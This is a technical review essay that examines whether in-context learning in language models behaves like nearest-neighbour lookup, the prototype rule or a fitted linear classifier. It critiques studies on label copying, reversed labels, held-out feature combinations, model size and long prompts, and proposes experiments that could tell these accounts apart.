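Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that in-context learning is closer to kNN than to logistic regression, and describe the difference as small but consistent. With 10 examples, their kappas average 0.515 for kNN and 0.492 for logistic regression across the six datasets and three models. With 20 examples, the averages are 0.519 and 0.522, so kNN no longer has an advantage.

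A lead of 0.02 in kappa is tiny, equal to one percentage point of agreement when there are two equally common labels. If kNN and logistic regression disagreed on a tenth of the queries, the model would match kNN on 55% of those and logistic regression on 45%. In a sample of 50, a tenth is five queries. The difference on AG News, 0.87 against 0.84, amounts to a single query.

The design also made a large difference unlikely. Logistic regression cannot learn from one example, so the researchers replaced it with 1-NN in that condition, which made the two sets of kappas identical. Even with 10 examples, 49% of the AG News prompts and 34% of the News Category prompts contained only one label, so both classifiers had to predict that label.

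The study compared two local methods, because the logistic regression saw only the query's neighbours. This restriction matters more than the sample size. An ordinary linear classifier has one boundary for the whole dataset, but here each query had its own boundary, fitted to nearby texts, and many short straight boundaries can together form a curved one.

The two classifiers also represented the texts differently. Sentence-BERT vectors determined which examples kNN could use, while logistic regression used word counts, weighted towards rarer words. A query word that appears in none of the ten examples adds nothing to the logistic regression score. If the query shares no words with the examples, the prediction depends only on the threshold, which normally favours the most common label in the prompt, the same label kNN predicts.

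As in the tests on tables with retrieved rows, a model could match unweighted kNN perfectly just by counting the labels in the prompt. Weighting the votes by similarity hardly changed kNN's accuracy, but the paper reports kappas only for the unweighted version.

The two classifiers' accuracies differ most on SemEval-2019, where the language models are closer to logistic regression. With 10 examples, accuracy is 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.62 for Llama and 0.59 for Qwen, compared with 0.56 for logistic regression and 0.46 for kNN. All three models also agree more with logistic regression than with kNN, as measured by kappa, with both 10 and 20 examples. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference in kappa is 0.16. Logistic regression's higher accuracy would produce about half of that difference (0.08) even if errors were independent and spread evenly over four equally common labels.

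### Relevant examples and prior knowledge

To explain when language models resemble the classifiers, Narnoli and Surdeanu mainly propose that a model follows its examples when they are relevant to the query, and otherwise relies on prior knowledge, which the classifiers don't have.

SST-2 with one example gives the clearest evidence of prior knowledge. Any method that relies only on that example has to return its label, which is right for 68% of the queries. GPT-4o-mini scored 92%, so it must have given a different label from the one in its prompt for at least 24% of the queries. Its accuracy was also 92% with 10, 20 and 30 examples.

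The evidence that relevance controls the switch is weaker. One annotator marked whether each of 1,550 examples per dataset was relevant to its query, and the researchers correlated each dataset's average relevance with the kappa between model and classifier. The highest correlation they report is 0.795, for GPT-4o-mini and kNN with 20 examples. With only six data points, one per dataset, a correlation has to reach 0.811 to be significant at the 5% level. The corresponding correlations for Llama and Qwen are 0.52 and 0.51.

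Other differences between the datasets could also produce such a correlation. For example, similar texts make it easy to judge topic but not authorship. Some of the relevant examples were also nearly identical to the query. One of the ten retrieved examples the paper lists for the AG News headline "Airlines Agree to Cuts at O'Hare" is the same headline. Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link, and propose testing for one by giving the same model good and bad examples for the same dataset.

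They did run a related check on the fallback itself. Each model labelled 50 queries per dataset twice, once with no examples and once with ten poor ones. If poor examples make a model rely on prior knowledge, the two sets of labels should match. For GPT-4o-mini, agreement between the two sets, measured by kappa, was 0.98 on News Category and 0.96 on AuTexTification, but 0.13 on SemEval-2019. On AuTexTification, kappa was 0.09 for Llama and 0.05 for Qwen. The paper describes the vast majority of the 18 kappas as substantial or better, but only seven exceed 0.6, the conventional threshold for substantial agreement. The models evidently ignore poor examples in some cases, but in others the examples change many of their answers.

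Low agreement with kNN may also result from using the wrong measure of similarity. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 judge the sentiment of film reviews, giving it the three most similar labelled sentences from SST-2 as examples for each review. When a general-purpose text encoder chose the examples, GPT-3 scored 92.0%, while a majority vote of the three labels scored 50.2%, no better than guessing. After the researchers trained the encoder on sentiment, the vote scored 92.5% and GPT-3 scored 93.4%.

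So kNN behaves very differently from GPT-3 in one space but performs almost as well as GPT-3 in another. A general encoder probably places reviews of similar films close together whether or not the reviewers liked them. A language model could instead compare sentences by sentiment, which a test using Sentence-BERT's neighbours would not detect. A different measure of similarity can't explain the one-example result on SST-2, however, because the choice of distance makes no difference when there is only one neighbour.

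### What a vote of the neighbours leaves over

More recent work measures how much of a model's benefit from retrieved examples can be reproduced by a plain vote. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used three political datasets, including one of sentences from party manifestos, with 49 labels, and one of reports of political violence in Pakistan, with 12. They scored methods by weighted F1, which combines missed and mistaken labels into a number between 0 and 1.

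For Mistral-7B, adding the nearest examples to a prompt that already defined the labels raised the score from 0.404 to 0.551 on the manifestos and from 0.548 to 0.774 on the violence reports. A vote of the same examples scored 0.515 and 0.760, so its lead over the prompt without examples was 75% and 93% of the model's gain. For Llama-3.3-70B, the same calculation gives only 35% and 55%, mainly because that model did better without examples. These percentages also compare scores rather than individual answers.

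The pattern within the datasets matches the one Wang and colleagues found on tables. When all the neighbours of a manifesto sentence had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time and Mistral 83.1%. In the quarter of cases where the vote between the top two labels was closest, the vote was right 28.9% of the time and Mistral 47.6%. A model that only counted labels could not beat the vote by so much in these close cases.

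Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, tested label counting more directly. They replaced each retrieved example with another from the same class, so the prompt kept the same labels but no longer contained the closest texts. A majority vote would give the same answer. On HWU64, a set of requests to a digital assistant with 64 possible intentions, LLaMA-7B and OPT-175B became less accurate, so they were using the similarity of individual texts. On GoEmotions, which asks for the emotion in a comment, the replacement made almost no difference.

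Milios and colleagues also compared the models with 1-NN, which used Sentence-BERT's vectors and ten training texts per class. On HWU64, 1-NN was 75.5% accurate, and LLaMA-2-7B was 87.8% accurate with 20 examples in its prompt. The gap was much smaller on a set of banking questions, where 1-NN was 85.4% accurate and LLaMA-2-7B was 89.5% accurate.

### Copying the label of an identical text

If a model looks up similar examples, it should copy even a wrong label from an example that is identical to the query. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested this on customer reviews by adding the query itself to the examples. When the added example had the correct label, GPT-J gave that label 90.8% of the time and the larger GPT-NeoX 94.2%. When the label was wrong, they still gave it 73.9% and 81.7% of the time. Lyu and colleagues call this the copying effect.

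It also helps explain an earlier finding that models often do nearly as well with random labels in the prompt as with correct ones. In the same study, this held for GPT-J when the examples were chosen at random, but random labels made it much less accurate when the examples were the query's nearest neighbours. A wrong label apparently reduces accuracy most when its example is similar to the query.

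The scoring method may have exaggerated the effect. Lyu and colleagues scored each label by how probable the text was after it, rather than how probable the label was after the text. If the prompt already contains the same review after the word "great", a model that continues repeated passages will give the review a higher probability after "great", even if it isn't classifying the review.

The copying effect is good evidence that individual examples matter, but weaker evidence for 1-NN over a fitted boundary. 1-NN would copy the label of an identical example every time. The prototype rule would do so less often, because one text among about eight has a limited effect on a class average. Logistic regression with a weak penalty would also copy, because a flat boundary can almost always separate 16 texts in a space with hundreds of dimensions, even when some labels are wrong.

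Another result counts against strict 1-NN. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), models classified SST-2 sentences with ten examples in the prompt. When one of the ten was a copy of the query, the models did not reliably give the copy's label, as 1-NN would. With four copies they did, whether the labels were ordinary, flipped or arbitrary. A similarity-weighted vote with a fairly wide window would behave more like these models, because several copies can outweigh the other examples.

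Copying also depends on whether the model recognises the task. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested recognition by checking whether a word such as "capital" could be read from the model's internal vectors at the label tokens of a prompt about countries and capitals. They then grouped cases by whether the model recognised the task and whether the prompt contained a similar example.

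| | A similar example in the prompt | No similar example |
|---|---|---|
| Task recognised | Prior knowledge and the example's label both have an influence | Prior knowledge, with little benefit from more examples |
| Task not recognised | The model copies the similar example's label | The model tends to give the first example's label |

The similar example was again the query itself, so the left-hand column describes an extreme case. The recognised tasks (sentiment, capitals and the colours of objects) also differ from the unrecognised ones (types of question and emotions in conversations) in ways other than recognition. Still, the table adds a condition to Narnoli and Surdeanu's account. Irrelevant examples lead the model to use helpful prior knowledge only if it knows what the task is. Otherwise it may rely on a label's position in the prompt, which neither kNN nor a linear classifier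 would use.

### Recognising a task and learning it

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave this distinction its usual names. Task recognition means working out from the prompt which familiar task it contains, then applying prior knowledge. Task learning means picking up a new connection between inputs and labels. A model that only recognises tasks needs to see the inputs and the labels but not which belongs to which:

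$$p(y\mid x,\{(x_i,y_i)\})=p(y\mid x,\{x_i\},\{y_i\}).$$

Randomly assigned labels provide a simple test of this. Recognition can still work with them, but kNN and every kind of linear classifier should drop to chance, because they rely only on the example pairs. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models this way on 16 classification datasets. Given eight randomly labelled examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, averaged about 10 percentage points above chance. Neither kNN nor a linear classifier can account for that part of a model's accuracy.

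To isolate learning from recognition, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned to the classes for each query, and removed any description of the task. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B could be as accurate with these labels as with ordinary ones. The models were clearly using the pairs of inputs and labels, but the result doesn't show how. Pan and colleagues point out that a model might connect the new symbols to a distinction it already knows, which would be an advanced kind of recognition. The "predict-then-retrieve" account of arbitrary labels describes such a process.

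Later work suggests that the two abilities are partly separate inside a model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces recognition to attention heads that attend more to the examples' labels, and learning to heads that attend more to the query. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. An agreement score on ordinary text tasks reflects both abilities, so a low kappa with kNN may mean that a model learns from its examples in some other way, or that it hardly needed to learn from them.

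### Running kNN on a model's outputs

Instead of asking whether a language model resembles kNN, one can add kNN to it and see what changes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *kNN Prompting*, put one example of each class in a prompt and kept the other labelled texts aside. They then added each of those texts to the prompt in turn, as if it were the query, and stored the model's probabilities for every possible next token. A new query goes through the same prompt, and the method gives it the majority label of the three texts with the most similar probabilities. If the query's probabilities are $p$ and a stored text's are $p_i$, the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

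$$D(p\,\|\,p_i)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p_i(v)},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

With eight labelled texts per class, GPT-2 XL averaged 77.1% accuracy on six datasets with this method and 63.3% with ordinary prompting. Both methods had the same labelled texts, so the model's outputs contained information about the label that ordinary prompting didn't use. When the researchers kept only the probabilities of the label words, accuracy fell to 72.9%, so some of that information was in the probabilities of words that weren't permitted answers.

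Ordinary prompting therefore can't amount to kNN on these outputs, at least in GPT-2 XL. The improvement probably arises because the model favours some label words whatever the text. This bias affects the query and the stored texts alike, so comparing them largely cancels it. As with Xiong and colleagues' linear learners, a classifier can work well on a model's representations without being the one the model uses.

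### An experiment that could separate the candidates

A better test would use queries on which the candidate classifiers disagree, such as this sentence from the manifesto data: "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit." Its nearest example is labelled economic growth, while a vote of its eight nearest neighbours ties, and similarity breaks the tie in favour of equality. The correct label is market regulation. Mistral-7B answered economic growth, as 1-NN would. It would take several hundred such queries to show which classifier the model resembles.

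*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on this principle, though not a test of classification. Its prompts define endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. An example gives "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the query is for many big wugs. The rule gives "wug-or-nak", but copying the example's endings gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the rule's and three were in between. Another example in the prompt is about many small things and matches the query equally well, so this is not quite a test of 1-NN. But the results show that models can differ sharply when the two strategies predict different answers.

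A classification experiment could start with 40 randomly chosen examples and use the same ones for every query. Logistic regression would then have a single boundary, and the model would have to find the relevant examples itself. Arbitrary labels would remove most of the help from prior knowledge, especially if each prompt were run again with the labels swapped. The rule behind the labels should also match no familiar concept, as was true of the minor directions in Xiong and colleagues' experiment, provided that the model can learn the rule.

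All the classifiers should use the same vectors, which the language model would compute for each text separately. The researcher would fit 1-NN, a vote of several neighbours, the prototype rule and logistic regression with several penalties, then count how often the model's label matches each classifier's on queries where the classifiers disagree. With 400 such queries, the margin of error on an even split is about 5 percentage points. Repeating the prompts with the examples in a different order would show how often the model gives the same query the same label.

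Changing a few examples would then test whether the match holds for the right reason.

| Change to the prompt | 1-NN | Prototype rule | Prior knowledge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest example gets the wrong label | The answer changes | The answer changes only if the query is near the boundary | No change |
| Several distant examples get the wrong label | No change | The boundary moves, so answers near it change | No change |
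| A different text of the same class replaces the nearest example | The answer may change | Very little change | No change |

Relabelling examples far from the query would be the most informative of these changes, because it can change the prediction of logistic regression but never that of 1-NN. This difference remains even when a weak penalty lets logistic regression copy the nearest label, as 1-NN does.

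## How the answer changes with model size

Three kinds of example are enough to make similarity and a fitted boundary give different answers. Suppose a prompt labels red triangles "hib", red squares "hib" and blue squares "fep", then asks about a blue triangle. The blue triangle shares its shape with a hib and its colour with a fep, so similarity gives a tie. But colour alone predicts every label in the prompt, and a rule based on colour labels the blue triangle "fep". Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave this test to small transformers and to pretrained language models of three sizes. They write the examples as AX, AW and BW, and the held-out combination as BX.

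### What the test separates

To apply the classifiers, we code red as −1 and blue as 1, and square as −1 and triangle as 1. The query is then (1, 1).

| Example | Coordinates | Label | Distance to the query | Dot product with the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle (AX) | (−1, 1) | hib | 2 | 0 |
| Red square (AW) | (−1, −1) | hib | 2.83 | −2 |
| Blue square (BW) | (1, −1) | fep | 2 | 0 |

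The query's two nearest neighbours are equally close and have different labels, so 1-NN ties. The maximum-margin line, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes, is $x_1=0$. The query is on the fep side, so this line predicts fep. The class averages are (−1, 0) for hib and (1, −1) for fep. The query is 2.24 from the hib average and 2 from the fep average, so the prototype rule also predicts fep. One gradient step from zero, with fep as 1 and hib as −1, gives weights proportional to (3, −1). The query's score is then positive, so the prediction is again fep.

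The gradient step's score comes entirely from the red square. Its negative dot product turns its hib label into a vote for fep, as happened with the distant examples in the seven-point prompt. A softmax vote cannot reverse a label in this way. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, it gives fep only 47% and predicts hib.

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapted the test from psychology and tried it on ordinary classifiers. It compared each classifier's answers before and after adding the AX examples, the red triangles. A colour rule already fits these examples, so adding them shouldn't change its answer, but it does create the tie for a classifier that compares examples by similarity. Adding them didn't affect logistic regression but strongly affected Gaussian processes, more so when similarity fell off faster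 with distance.

The result also depends on how the inputs are represented. When Dasgupta and colleagues gave logistic regression a third feature, the product of the other two, it behaved partly like a similarity-based method unless they penalized it for using many features. In the coloured-shapes example, the third feature puts the query equally far from all three examples, and both the prototype rule and the maximum-margin line then answer hib. A model that fails to answer fep could therefore still be a linear classifier if its features encode whole combinations of colour and shape. A similarity vote would also answer fep if it gave colour more weight than shape. The test distinguishes models that rely on the predictive feature from models that compare all features equally, which is close to, but not the same as, distinguishing a linear fit from lookup.

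### Small transformers, from the prompt and from the weights

Chan and colleagues first trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on artificial inputs, in which one list of 32 numbers replaced the colour and another replaced the shape. To teach the models to use their prompts, they used training sequences with four examples from each of three classes and a query from one of those classes. Both strategies work equally well on such sequences, so this training favours neither.

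On the held-out combination, these transformers split their answers evenly between the two labels. The prompt also contained examples of a third label, which they could have chosen, so they were not just guessing. The researchers showed BW twice as often as the other combinations to keep the labels equally common. This repetition would have tilted a vote that counted every copy towards BW's label, but the results had the same pattern without it.

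When the same kind of transformer had to learn the labels during training, because its prompts contained no useful information, it always gave BW's label. So it generalized by rule from its weights and by similarity from its prompt. More layers, attention heads or classes did not make its generalization from prompts more rule-based.

Changing the training data removed the similarity bias. In a further experiment, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences that ended with the held-out combination, for which the correct answer was always BW's label. They reassigned inputs and labels in every sequence so that the model could not memorize particular answers. The model then followed the rule on new sequences every time. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language has a similar effect, because it contains many regularities that depend on only a few features. But their training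 sequences had exactly the same form as the test, so the experiment does not show that ordinary text removes the bias.

### Three pretrained models

The pretrained models had 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. For these models, the researchers wrote the inputs as colour and shape words, as in the blue-triangle example, and repeated each combination six times in shuffled order.

A pretrained model may tend to classify by one feature whatever the examples show. To measure this, Chan and colleagues used a control prompt with only red triangles (hib) and blue squares (fep), in which colour and shape predict the labels equally well. Given a blue triangle, the 70-billion-parameter model tended to label it by colour, so it would often answer fep in the main test even if it ignored the evidence that colour matters. They measured rule-following by how much more often a model labelled by colour when the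 prompt also included red squares. They also ran a version in which shape was the predictive feature.

The largest model followed the predictive feature more often than it did in the control, whether that feature was colour or shape. The effect was smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model, and the 1-billion-parameter model behaved almost exactly as if it classified by similarity alone. Even the largest model was only partly rule-like, and it sometimes answered with a word that was not a label in the prompt.

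The added examples also made one label more common. In the control, each label appeared six times. In the main test, the label that the rule predicts still appeared six times, but the other label appeared twelve times. A preference for the more common label would lead a model away from the rule's prediction, so it can't explain the largest model's result. But it could have hidden a weak tendency towards rules in the smallest model.

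*ICLEval* (2024) found a similar contrast on other tasks. Larger models were generally better at learning rules from examples, but not clearly better at copying text exactly from the prompt. Training matters as well as size, since LLaMA-7B and LLaMA3-8B are nearly the same size but scored 0.33 and 0.87 on one copying task. Larger models also don't always behave more like a simple fitted classifier. When Zhao and colleagues mapped how models classified points in a plane, they found no link between a model's size and the smoothness of its boundaries.

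### Labels that contradict their meaning

Larger models also rely more on the labels in the prompt when those labels conflict with prior knowledge. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels of examples in two-class text tasks, labelling positive reviews negative, for example. They gave the models 16 examples per class but scored the answers against the original labels. A model that follows the reversed labels should therefore score below 50%.

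When every label was reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and that of Google's PaLM-540B fell to 31%. Smaller models' accuracy changed much less and often stayed above 50%. Factors other than size also mattered, because the largest original GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance. On one task, separating subjective from objective sentences, even small models followed the reversed labels.

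When Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. They tested Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained on code, on whether one sentence follows from another. With eight examples per class, the largest Codex model scored over 80%, while the others were near chance. Small models could still learn arbitrary labels on easier tasks such as sentiment classification. In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024), accuracy with reassigned labels generally rose with model size, but even LLaMA2-7B was well above chance with 32 examples.

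In another experiment, the researchers replaced words in the inputs with other words. When they replaced every word, even the largest models performed at chance on almost every task. If each word has its own fixed replacement throughout a prompt, two texts still share as many words as they did originally, so kNN or a linear classifier based on word counts would give the same answers as before the replacement. The language models evidently need inputs whose meaning they can represent.

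These results don't favour lookup over a linear fit, because 1-NN, the prototype rule and logistic regression don't use the meaning of the labels and would all follow reversed or arbitrary ones. A model that follows such labels more closely therefore behaves more like all three.

Reversing only some of the labels could distinguish 1-NN from the prototype rule. If 1-NN is 90% accurate with correct labels and a random quarter of the labels are then reversed, its accuracy falls to $0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25=70\%$. The prototype rule should lose less accuracy, because wrong labels partly cancel out in the averages. Wei and colleagues varied the share of reversed labels, but only with meaningful labels, where prior knowledge can also protect a model's accuracy. Repeating the experiment with "Foo" and "Bar" as labels would be a better test.

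Newer models of moderate size still follow reversed labels only partly. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using at most eight examples. With reversed labels, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.4% on SST-2, down from 92.5% with correct ones, so it followed the prompt about half the time. The paper concludes that such models cannot override a label's meaning, because their "semantic override rate" was zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

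*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) shows that small models can learn reversed labels on some tasks. On tasks about understanding information given in the prompt, all the models tested learned them to some extent, including two with only about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The size at which a model begins to follow the prompt therefore depends on the task, the number of examples and the training.

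### A linear task with 16 columns

Wei and colleagues' last task was explicitly linear classification. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and a hidden rule set its label by comparing a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold. With 16 examples per class, the largest Codex model was right about 69% of the time, 19 percentage points above chance. The smaller Codex models beat chance by at most 9 points.

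Accuracy on a linear task does not show that a model used a linear method. A rough calculation puts accuracy on this task at about 65% for 1-NN and 77% for the prototype rule. The model scored 69% on only 100 queries, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points, so its accuracy is compatible with either method. The researchers did not compare the model's individual predictions with those of any classifier.

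The task also has a shortcut like the one in the TwoNorm table. The paper's algorithm draws the hidden weights the same way as the inputs, so the weights are all positive, and an input with high numbers usually has a high weighted total. Without learning any weights, a classifier could add up the 16 numbers and compare the sum with a threshold between the classes. It would be right a little over 80% of the time, more often than the largest Codex model was.

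The result also does not clearly show an effect of size, because OpenAI had not published the sizes of the Codex models, and the models may have differed in training too. The PaLM models, which differ only in size, performed about equally well with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on tasks with up to eight columns. No language model beat the baseline, a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel, which is not restricted to straight boundaries in the original columns.

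### Why larger models respond more to the examples

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation. They analyse a single layer of linear attention trained on regression problems and measure its size by the number $r$ of independent directions along which it can compare inputs. They prove that the best layer of size $r$ uses the $r$ directions along which inputs varied most in training and ignores the rest.

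Suppose the labels depend only on directions that the layer already covers. If the training prompts were long, the average squared error with $M$ examples is approximately

$$\frac{(r+1)S+r\sigma^2}{M},$$

where $S$ is the variance of the labels without noise and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With 16 examples and $S=\sigma^2=1$, the error is 0.56 for $r=4$ and 2.06 for $r=16$. The larger layer does worse because it also picks up chance correlations between the labels and the 12 irrelevant directions. But if the labels depend on some of those directions, the smaller layer cannot use them and the larger one can. More capacity therefore makes a layer more responsive both to real patterns in the examples and to accidental ones.

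The layer's predictions are linear in the query at any size, so in this theory a larger layer uses different features but is still a linear classifier. The theory also explains the effect of random label errors better than the effect of reversing every label. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the labels, so reversing them all reverses the prediction at any size, and there is no prior knowledge for the examples to override. Shi and colleagues also analyse a two-layer model in which each label is the product of two hidden features. Reversing every label leaves this model's output unchanged at any size, because each unit has a partner that responds to the opposite sign. Neither model reproduces the difference between small and large language models when all the labels are reversed.

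Their experiments with Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters did show that difference. When they added irrelevant sentences to the examples, Llama 2 70B attended to both the original and the irrelevant sentences, while the 13-billion-parameter version attended mainly to the original ones. This fits the idea that larger models cover more features, although they measured attention only in the final layer and on only 100 prompts.

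Gao and Gao include prior knowledge in their explanation. They measured the log odds between two labels in four Qwen3 base models, running each prompt once with ordinary labels and once with reversed labels. The average of the two results gives the effect of the examples, and half the difference gives the effect of the label words' meaning. These effects add together when the labels are ordinary and oppose each other when they are reversed.

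| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Pull of the words' meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Log odds for the prompt's label when reversed | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

The pull of the examples and the pull of the words' meaning both grow with model size, but the pull of the examples grows faster. The two cancel out in the smallest model, while the largest favours the prompt's label by a factor of about 2.9. All four models have heads that look up labels by class. The combined effect of these heads grows with size, as does the effect of heads that suppress the words' meaning. Gao and Gao conclude that larger models follow reversed labels because the balance between existing parts has shifted, not because they have acquired a new part. The evidence comes from one model family and stops at 8 billion parameters.

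Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, had less consistent effects. Wei and colleagues found that it made PaLM models less likely to follow reversed labels, and none of the tuned versions scored below chance. In Qwen3-4B, tuning multiplied both pulls by about 2.5 and left the balance between them nearly unchanged.

The lookup circuit could also explain why larger models looked more rule-like in Chan and colleagues' results. If a model matched the query to the examples by colour alone, it would retrieve "fep" for a blue triangle without fitting a boundary. It would only have to infer from the prompt that colour was the property to match. Larger models may be better at this inference, which would fit Yin and Steinhardt's finding that heads carrying a compressed description of the task matter more as models grow. Nobody appears to have traced the circuit on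 the held-out-combination test, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

### Newer models and written reasoning

No one appears to have published results from repeating the held-out-combination test on a model from 2025 or 2026, including reasoning models, which can work out a rule in writing before they answer. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) uses similar material, with rules such as "shape has the majority color", but it tests how well a fine-tuned model predicts people's answers. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues found that large pretrained models can generalize better from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning, for example when they have to reverse a relation. By contrast, Chan and colleagues' small transformers generalized by rule only from information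 in their weights, but the two studies test different kinds of generalization.

Evidence from other rule-learning tasks is mixed on whether written reasoning helps. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared immediate answers with answers after written reasoning in 16 models, on nine sets of tasks with a hidden pattern. Immediate answers were on average 5.1 percentage points more accurate. The models found it harder to find a rule than to apply one they were given. On one set of tasks, they were right 16.65% of the time after reasoning, but found and correctly applied the true rule only 5.32% of the time. Many correct answers must therefore have come from something other than the rule the model wrote down. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes labelled points well while stating the wrong formula.

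Zheng and colleagues also tested three early reasoning models on three of the task sets. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, o1-mini 18.7% and QwQ-32B 13.5%, while four ordinary models that answered immediately scored between 22.5% and 28.4%. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models did worse than others at inferring hidden rules in four games. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), however, reports moderate gains from techniques meant to improve reasoning. All these models are far behind those of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to current reasoning models.

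A current model could probably write down that colour explains all the labels and then answer fep. That would show it can find and apply a rule in writing, but not which method it uses when it answers immediately. The same model should therefore be tested with and without written reasoning. If it split its answers when responding immediately but followed the rule after writing, the rule would come from its written reasoning. The prompts should use invented words for the features as well as the labels, since a model may have read about coloured shapes called hib and fep.

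## How the answer changes with the number of examples

Adding examples to a prompt helps a model that looks up neighbours by making a close match to the query more likely, and helps a model that fits a linear boundary because every example, near or far, makes the boundary more precise. In theory, the two improve at different rates. If examples lie evenly across $d$ dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest one takes $2^d$ times as many examples, which is 4 times as many in a plane and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. Halving the typical error in a linear boundary's direction takes about 4 times as many, whatever the number of dimensions.

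Adding examples can help the prototype rule much more than 1-NN. On Garnelo and Czarnecki's linear dataset, which has 32 independent columns, going from 120 to 1,920 examples would, by a rough calculation, raise the prototype rule's accuracy from about 82% to 95%, but 1-NN's only from about 65% to just under 70%.

However, texts are not spread evenly across a space. A bank's customers ask the same few things in slightly different words, so even a few examples may include a close match, and accuracy could rise quickly whether the model works like nearest-neighbour lookup or linear classification. The slight lean towards kNN in Narnoli and Surdeanu's models disappeared between 10 and 20 examples, but prompts can now hold thousands. To tell the two accounts apart at that scale, researchers have controlled which examples a model receives and which of them can influence one another.

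### Retrieved and random examples

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested models of about 7 billion parameters on five text classification datasets with between 6 and 151 labels. For a version of Llama 2 adapted to accept 80,000 tokens, going from 10 to 1,000 randomly chosen examples raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points. Accuracy continued to rise past 2,000 examples, but the model had already reached 95% of its best accuracy with between 75 and 1,000 examples, depending on the dataset.

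Some of the early gain would occur with any classifier, because a longer prompt contains more of the labels. Banking-77, a set of customer questions, has 77 labels. If they were equally common, 10 random examples would include about 12% of the labels on average, and 100 would include about 73%.

The researchers also compared random examples with examples retrieved for each query by BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rarer words more weight. On Banking-77, retrieval improved accuracy by 51.5 points with one example but only 4.9 points with 1,500. Lookup could explain why the gain shrank, because 1,500 random examples will often include one nearly as close to the query as the best match.

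But retrieval's advantage over random selection would shrink with more examples for almost any classifier. With one example, a randomly chosen text has the right label about once in 77 times, so retrieval has a huge advantage before the model does anything. With 1,500, the random set contains about 15% of the 10,003 available texts. BM25 may also run out of texts that share words with the query, and the researchers filled any remaining places at random. If the prompt held every available text, the retrieved and random sets would be identical.

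The results from retrieving more examples are more informative. A 1-NN classifier that used BM25 to measure similarity would give the same answer with one retrieved example as with 1,500, because the closest example is always retrieved first. The language models kept getting slightly more accurate as the retrieved set grew, so they were using more than the closest example.

Longer prompts also made the models less sensitive to the order of the examples. Reordering 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many predictions as reordering 10. The candidate classifiers all ignore order, so the models became more like all of them in this respect.

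Larger models may need fewer examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, both strong models in 2024, levelled off fairly early on Clinic-150, a set of requests with 151 labels. At least part of their improvement came from giving fewer invalid labels, which is weak evidence of how they chose between the valid ones.

### Limiting attention between examples

To find out why long prompts help, Bertsch and colleagues restricted which examples could attend to one another. They divided the examples into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block of the prompt. The query could still attend to everything.

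On Banking-77, the model recovered 95% of its full-attention accuracy when each example could attend only to others in its block of 50. When Bertsch and colleagues kept the block size fixed and added more blocks, accuracy rose sharply, provided that each block had at least about 10 examples. Accuracy depended mainly on how many examples the query could draw on, which the researchers interpret as lookup. If the model built a complex boundary by comparing examples across the whole prompt, cutting most of the connections between them should greatly reduce accuracy.

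A linear rule could also work under the same restriction. In the sum that performs one gradient step from zero, each term needs only one example and the query, so no example has to attend to another. A model could therefore compute this sum, or something close to the prototype rule, when it reaches the query. Adding more blocks would also help such a model, because averages become more precise with more examples.

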